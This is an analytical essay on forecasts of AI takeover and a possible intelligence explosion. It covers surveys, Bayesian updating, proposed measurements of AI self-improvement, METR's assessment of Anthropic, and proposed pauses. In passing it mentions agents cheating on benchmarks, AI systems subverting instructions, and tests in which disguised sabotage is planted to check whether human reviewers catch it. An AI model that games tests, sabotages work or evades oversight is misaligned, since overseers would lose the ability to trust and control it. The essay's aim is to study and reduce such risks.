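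Disagreement about when powerful AI would arrive explains only part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Among participants who also answered a later survey, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. When the organisers told both groups to assume human-level AI by 2070, the experts' median was still six times as high. The superforecasters doubted that killing people in remote places was logistically feasible, and they expected humans to defend themselves. The more worried forecasters replied that an AI might improve itself until it had the means, and might need to succeed only once.

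When the institute scored some of the tournament's early questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. AI did so in July 2025. Accuracy on questions like these is weak evidence of who is right about extinction, since someone can be wrong about benchmarks and right about how hard it is to kill billions of people. But the superforecasters' larger error weakens the case for trusting the lower extinction estimates because superforecasters gave them.

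Later forecasts have had the same problem. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at about 4 hours.

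### What surveys of researchers measure

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its latest results, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. About 10% of those invited replied, and the organisers think researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

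The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap between events that sound almost the same.

Critics raised a related objection to an earlier round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes researchers who thought the answers were pushed towards alarm by the framing of the questions and by AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions about extinction-like outcomes gave similar results in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. That is a fair reply on wording, but all four questions prompted people to think about extinction.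 Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers and found little concern about an existential threat. Both results can be right, because a researcher who never brings up extinction unprompted may still write down 5% when asked.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This appears to be the poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found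 it somewhat plausible and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. About a quarter thought AI could already improve itself in this way.

With 103 respondents, each of the larger percentages is uncertain by about 9 points either way, even if the sample were random. Respondents might also mean different probabilities by "very plausible", such as 5% for one and 60% for another. The same poll did ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe this century, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least 10%. But the danger respondents most often put first for the next ten years was malicious use by people, which the definition of takeover leaves out.

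Loose definitions of catastrophe can produce even more alarming estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The paper's examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single very bad cyberattack might cause losses that large.

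### Whether the numbers mean anything

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a record of past impacts. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable cases nor a tested theory, so their estimates are personal hunches that look like knowledge when written as percentages.

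Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Christiano himself says that his figure is subjective and has no reference class. The number 10% also turns up suspiciously often, attached to takeover within a year, extinction within ten, and extinction at no particular time. Those can't all be careful estimates of the same danger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. The models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers at best reflect the human debate. The 1,321 researchers in the comparison gave answers from 0% to 100%.

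Forecasters reply that refusing to write down a probability doesn't avoid the judgement. A company that trains its next model is acting as if the risk were acceptably low, and a stated number at least lets others ask where it came from. Numbers also make mistakes easier to see. The AI Futures Project knew that its model had failed because the model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to what happened, whereas "unlikely" would have left room for excuses. Superforecasters add that they have a good record, though Hadshar accepts that there is little evidence that it extends to AI, distant dates or unprecedented events.

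Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about testing forecasts of unlikely events. If one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events, another gives 0.1%, and none of the events happens, that result had a 37% chance under the first forecast and a 90% chance under the second. This favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 2.5. A forecaster's record on questions with probabilities near 50% does not show which of two tiny probabilities to believe.

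The forecasters are right that some decisions don't need a precise figure. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 differed by about a factor of ten, yet both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. A probability that could be 1% or 10% is enough to justify more research and better monitoring, but not to certify that a particular training run is safe, which requires an upper bound.

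### Why the argument has not converged

People who start from different probabilities can learn the same facts and stay at least as far apart. If METR's finding was twice as likely in a world heading for an intelligence explosion as in any other, it should move someone from 20% to 33% and someone else from 50% to 67%, which slightly widens the gap between them.

There may be evidence strong enough to outweigh people's initial estimates, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones, Cotra told readers that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". It is reasonable for people who trust METR to change their estimates a lot based on a summary, and for sceptics not to.

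Agreeing on one factor also does little to bring estimates of the overall probability closer together. Naam and the AI Futures Project could agree completely on how well benchmarks predict real research and still disagree about robots, motives and governments. In the tournament, the two groups remained far apart on nearly every AI question after months of argument, despite prizes for persuasion.

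Waiting won't soon settle disagreements about the risk either. If one person puts the yearly risk of takeover at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, a year without a takeover is only 1.11 times as likely on the second view as on the first. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 22 such years to shift the odds between the two views by a factor of ten.

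## Measurements and arguments that would narrow the range

Suppose one forecaster puts this year's chance of takeover at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence that would bring the first down to the second's figure. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(\text{no }T\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{no }T)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid \text{no }T)}$$

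Lowering the probability of a takeover within the year from 10% to 1% requires evidence that is 11 times as likely if no takeover is coming as if one is. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the odds must shrink by a factor of 99/9, or 11.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if no takeover is coming | What a 10% risk becomes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
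| 4 | 2.7% |
| 11 | 1% |
| 111 | 0.1% |

Few tests are that informative. If a test never gives false alarms, finding nothing is 11 times likelier in a safe world than in a dangerous one only if the test would catch the danger 91% of the time. Several weak results can add up. For example, four independent results, each twice as likely in a safe world, shift the odds by a factor of 16. But tests of the same company's models probably share blind spots, so the fourth result may add very little.

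Evidence about a single factor has to be even stronger. Suppose the 10% comes from a $P(R)$ of 0.5 and a combined 0.2 for the other three factors. To bring the total down to 1% through $R$ alone, $P(R)$ has to fall to 0.05. That moves its odds from 1:1 to 1:19, so the evidence must be 19 times as likely if the loop isn't about to run away as if it is.

If agents at a frontier company built a better model than its staff could, with no human help, hardly anyone would still think fully automated AI research was years away. No single observation would be as clear a sign of safety, because the months before an intelligence explosion might look ordinary.

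### Six measurements

The times in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that a company cooperates.

| Measurement | Factor | Result that would raise the risk | Result that would lower it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at fixed computing power | $R$ | Gains grow each quarter | Gains shrink each quarter | Six to nine months |
| Cutting a team's compute | $R$ | Output falls much less than compute | Output falls almost as much as compute | One to three months |
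| Withholding AI tools at random | $R$ | Work takes several times as long without AI | Little difference | One to two months |
| AI building a successor unaided | $R$ | Each successor is better at building the next | People still have to step in at the same points | Weeks for small models |
| Length of successive doublings | $R$ | Each is shorter | Each is longer | Over a year |
| Unfamiliar real work | $C$ | Models need little practice | Only trained skills improve | One or two model releases |

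**Fixed computing power.** A benchmark index rises partly because developers use more chips, but a software explosion would have to happen without additional chips. A rough correction is to subtract the 4.5 index points that Cunningham and colleagues associate with each doubling of training compute. If a company gained 27 points in a year in which its training compute quadrupled, about 9 came from compute and 18 from everything else.

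A company could also give its AI agents the same small budget every quarter and measure how good a model they produce. *RSI Arena* (2026) provides a design. Each agent got the same base model, 1,000 hours of a single chip's time and $300 for its own running costs. The instructions named no target benchmark, which gave the agents less reason to cheat, and the final tests used hidden data and blind comparisons by people. Repeating this with each new generation of agents would show whether AI was getting more out of the same chips. It would not show whether the gains hold at frontier scale, and Gundlach's results suggest that small tests miss a lot of what happens there.

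**Cutting compute.** Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal data on how far labour can replace chips would come from giving research teams random amounts of both. That would estimate the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which Whitfill and Wu could not pin down from past data. But a small cut would reveal little. With equal weights on labour and compute, a team's output would fall to these shares of normal:

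| Compute the team keeps | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| A tenth | 18% | 32% | 43% |

Suppose teams' output also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 30% of normal output. Telling an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 0.5 from one of 2 would then take about 370 teams with half their compute and another 370 with all of it. With a tenfold cut, about 22 of each would be enough. A tenfold cut also puts ten times as many researchers on each chip. An intelligence explosion would push a company in the same direction, so this experiment would need less extrapolation than past data do.

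Managers would be reluctant to take nine-tenths of the chips away from 22 teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour, which would be cheaper than human labour. Forty-four teams of agents, each with at most the RSI Arena budget, would occupy 2,000 chips for less than a day. The cheapest option on their list is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but that brings back the problems of self-reports.

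METR ran a trial in 2025 that withheld AI tools from open-source programmers on some tasks, and afterwards called the method promising as an early warning of automated AI research. Programmers' later refusal to work without AI would be less of an obstacle inside a company, which can assign the work. A company's trial could also be small if AI now speeds up work a lot. If the logarithm of task times has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 1.2-fold speed-up takes about 470 tasks with AI and 470 without, while detecting a twofold speed-up takes 33 of each.

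Such a trial would measure how much AI raises researchers' productivity, which code counts can't do. METR (2026) showed in July that two opposite explanations fit the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster while the extra code was worth little, or only somewhat faster while the extra code was worth a lot. A trial that compares finished research doesn't need to settle which is true. However, it would miss effects on projects lasting many months, and it wouldn't measure the pace of the whole company.

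Forecasters would learn more from the trial if they said beforehand how they would interpret the results. A Redwood Research author did this in the spring, writing in the title of a post on Anthropic's fourfold figure that a true gain of that size would "radically shorten" their timelines.

**Building a successor.** In June, *AutoTrainess* (2026) reported that even powerful agents struggled to manage a language model's training unless researchers packaged human know-how into their tools. In October, *Athanor* (2026) reported that a team of agents had turned a small raw model into a general assistant that matched or beat its maker's official version on average. Better agents may explain part of the difference, but the set-ups also differed, and the October agents had convenient tools and efficient starter code. They mostly recombined known methods, for example by merging the weights of each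 other's models.

Both experiments cover only the later stages of training. A fuller test would have a model design the data, the pretraining run and the graders for a small successor, then have the successor do the same. Researchers would measure how much better each generation is at building the next. If the second gain is half the first, the gains are shrinking, a possibility Good's argument did not rule out. Researchers can run this test safely with small models, but running it at frontier scale would itself create the danger they are trying to assess.

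Timing successive doublings is the most direct test for a runaway loop, but also the slowest. Under the assumptions used earlier, developers would need about 16 months of data to tell that $r$ was above 1. Estimates from shorter records depend heavily on analysts' choices. Forecasting AI Futures notes that Anthropic's own figures implied a 1.86-fold acceleration if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but a 4.28-fold acceleration if it changed with Opus 4.6.

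METR's estimate has drawn similar criticism. Ord argues that allowing for a one-off jump from Mythos Preview's larger training run cuts the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. Rodriguez accepts this point about the test scores, but relays a reply from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. Tadepalli reworked the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

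**Unfamiliar work.** Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, called METR's move to more creative evaluations a welcome change. Repeating METR's judgement tests with new questions at each release would be useful. If the share of AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful rose from zero to a third within two releases, that would be a strong reason to raise $P(C\mid R)$. If the share stayed at zero, that would be a weaker reason to lower the probability, because companies' internal models are ahead of the ones METR can publish results on.

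Most of these tests concern $R$, partly because the speed of research is easier to measure than motives or defences. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that cover more of the chain. Counts of incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions would inform $A$. Reviews of how well past oversight worked and records of how researchers spend their time would inform $F$. They note that nobody knows how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. A company could find out by planting known errors and disguised sabotage among the work its staff check. If reviewers caught 95 of 100 planted actions this quarter and 70 the next, people would be losing the ability to notice an attack.

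### What a proof could rule out

A theoretical limit could do what no small experiment can, because it would apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

A proven ceiling on software efficiency could narrow the range. If software could use today's chips at most eight times more efficiently than it does now, a software-only explosion would be impossible whatever the value of $r$, because an eightfold gain is less than a year's progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year. A thousandfold ceiling would leave room for about three years' progress, and so for an explosion.

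Known limits on computation are much too weak to narrow the range. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. For decades, the best proven minimum time for this was little more than the time it takes to read the numbers. Reading two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each takes 200 million steps, while the ordinary method of multiplying them takes a trillion multiplications, so the proof left room for a 5,000-fold gain. A stronger theorem would still cover only that step, and AI researchers could look for network designs that use less of it. Physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, constrain chips, but we can infer little from them about how well software uses those chips.

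An information limit would instead bear on $P(C\mid R)$. Suppose a skill depends on a million bits of knowledge that no text contains, and each real attempt yields one bit, success or failure. Then no learner can acquire the skill in fewer than a million attempts. Richer feedback would lower that number. Nobody knows how much of the knowledge needed for politics or warfare is missing from what people have written down.

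A minimum training time would limit the number of generations in a year, but bounding the year's progress also takes a limit on the gain in each generation. If each takes at least $m$ months and brings at most $G$ doublings of efficiency, the number of doublings in a year is at most

$$D=\frac{12}{m}\,G$$

If each generation takes three months and doubles software efficiency once, efficiency can rise at most 16-fold in a year, which equals about 1.2 years of ordinary progress. With three doublings per generation, the limit is about 4,000-fold, or 3.6 years. A proof that sets a floor on generation time, $m$, would also have to cover methods that update a model continuously, without a separate training run. At present, that floor is an observation about how companies train models.

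A proof-like argument about alignment would bound $P(A\mid R,C)$ regardless of the pace of research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested something in this direction in his September proposals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes possible checkpoints where a model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance without evidence of specific safety properties. To bring the total below 1% on its own, such evidence would have to show that fewer than one in a hundred of the systems able to overpower governments would try to do so.

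No one knows how to state as a theorem that an AI system won't try to take over. A proof would need a precise definition of trying to take over, a model of the world in which the system acts, and some assurance that its successors won't try either. Rice's theorem also rules out any single procedure that could decide, from the code of every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. People can still prove things about a particular system, but they would probably have to build it with a proof in mind. Companies currently train systems first and study them afterwards.

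Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

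### Evidence that arrives after the event

METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and found that the pace of progress had doubled. At that pace, 11 weeks brings as much progress as 22 weeks did before. At ten times the old pace, 11 weeks would bring about two years' worth, and the finished assessment would no longer describe the company accurately.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. On 5 November, METR published its judgement that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It had not said what it would do about this beyond evaluating the implications. People outside the company learned of the crossing only afterwards,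 and METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

Tests also become less useful as AI improves. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic lowered its confidence that AI had less than doubled the company's research speed because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Progress on a saturated test can appear to slow even when ability is rising as fast as before. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Replacing a saturated test takes time, and the new test has no past scores for comparison.

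Secrecy makes the delay worse. CSET found that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, which is patchy, and that the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on such research. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps with industry-wide totals made public. This would help officials and protect trade secrets, but everyone else would have to rely on the judgement of people who had seen the data, as they do with METR's redacted report.

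Forecasts can also change the risk they estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. If a forecast of a 10% chance of disaster frightens a company into waiting a year and no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether the 10% was right. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by giving separate figures for going ahead and for slowing down, as Christiano does, but only the figure for the path taken can be tested.

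### Evaluators inside the companies

Standing access for outside evaluators would shorten the delay, because they could update an estimate every month without first negotiating for data. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. It proposed, among other things, that companies host outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee and can publish what they find. By late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI had made a similar commitment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR's report, said the 11-week investigation was separate from this arrangement, according to ETV Bharat.

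Zvi thinks companies have not fully kept the promise, since they have intellectual property to protect and are giving less than full access. Amodei compares evaluators to the regulators who supervise banks. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have an effect only because governments can impose serious penalties.

Karpf is right about restraint, since an evaluator who finds a problem can only publish it. But to produce evidence, evaluators need access more than they need the power to punish. METR had no such power, yet its November assessment changed more forecasts than anything else this year. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong about the speed-up.

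Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers asked for firmer evidence in a paper published on 28 September by the University of Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity. According to Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*, the group tentatively forecasts that AI might automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. It estimates that one developer could then run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers.

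The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, describes a group's proposal that companies report to governments how much of their research AI does, and that regulators station supervisors inside the companies. The group also wants a mechanism for scaling back or pausing research that fails safety standards. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that the group proposes mandatory incident reports and considers an intelligence explosion far from certain. Limited compute, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent one.

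Mandatory reports would fill the largest gap in the public evidence on $R$. Anthropic chose when to publish its figure of 26%, how to define it and which records to use. If every developer had to report a comparable figure each month, outsiders could see within a quarter or two whether the share was still climbing and whether progress climbed with it. Someone would have to audit the reports, because a company under a legal limit tied to the figure would have a reason to define its work so that the share looked small.

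### How little a delay buys

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment, Amodei announced on 30 November. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

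The AI Futures Project ran these steps through its forecasting model. Lifland gives the median results.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the explosion | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

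The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. When the run starts in January, it will presumably include whatever the company's researchers have found by then. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. The figures for the longest wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model, which he calls generous. They come from the same model that did not predict METR's finding, so the ranking of the three steps is more reliable than the number of days.

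### Whether a pause would produce information

Besides delaying dangerous systems, a wait would let evaluators study each model before it helps build the next one. While the loop runs, every test result describes a model that the company is already replacing. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 77 days. A 14-day wait would cover less than a fifth of that time, but 77 days falls within the 60-to-90-day range. A wait that long would leave room for one thorough assessment per generation, provided that the evaluators had their access and tests ready on the first day.

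Amodei says a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, doubted in September that they were doing so. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

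Sceptics can point out that the most uncertain factors concern systems that don't exist yet. Two more months of studying today's models might yield results only 1.5 times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, which would lower a 10% risk estimate to 6.9%. A full stop would also end the series of doublings from which people could estimate $r$. A company that stops alone learns nothing about its rivals, who may use the time to catch up. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, chiefly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

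Lifland accepts that the United States' lead is too short for it to solve the problem alone, but draws the opposite conclusion. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if that failed. He thinks a very small risk requires many years of slower progress, so whether a pause leads to an agreement matters more than the information gained during it.

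Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* for starting with preparatory steps that would make it possible to slow down later and would have little downside if the danger proves overblown. This approach suits a government that can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%, as long as the option to slow down is ready before it is needed.

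Anthropic's 14-day wait could become one of the experiments described above, although the sceptics are right about a pause in which nothing else changes. For two weeks after each new model, the company's researchers must keep using the old one. If it then gave the new model to a random half of its teams and made the others wait another two weeks, comparing the two groups' progress would show, within a month of each release, how much each generation speeds up work on the next.
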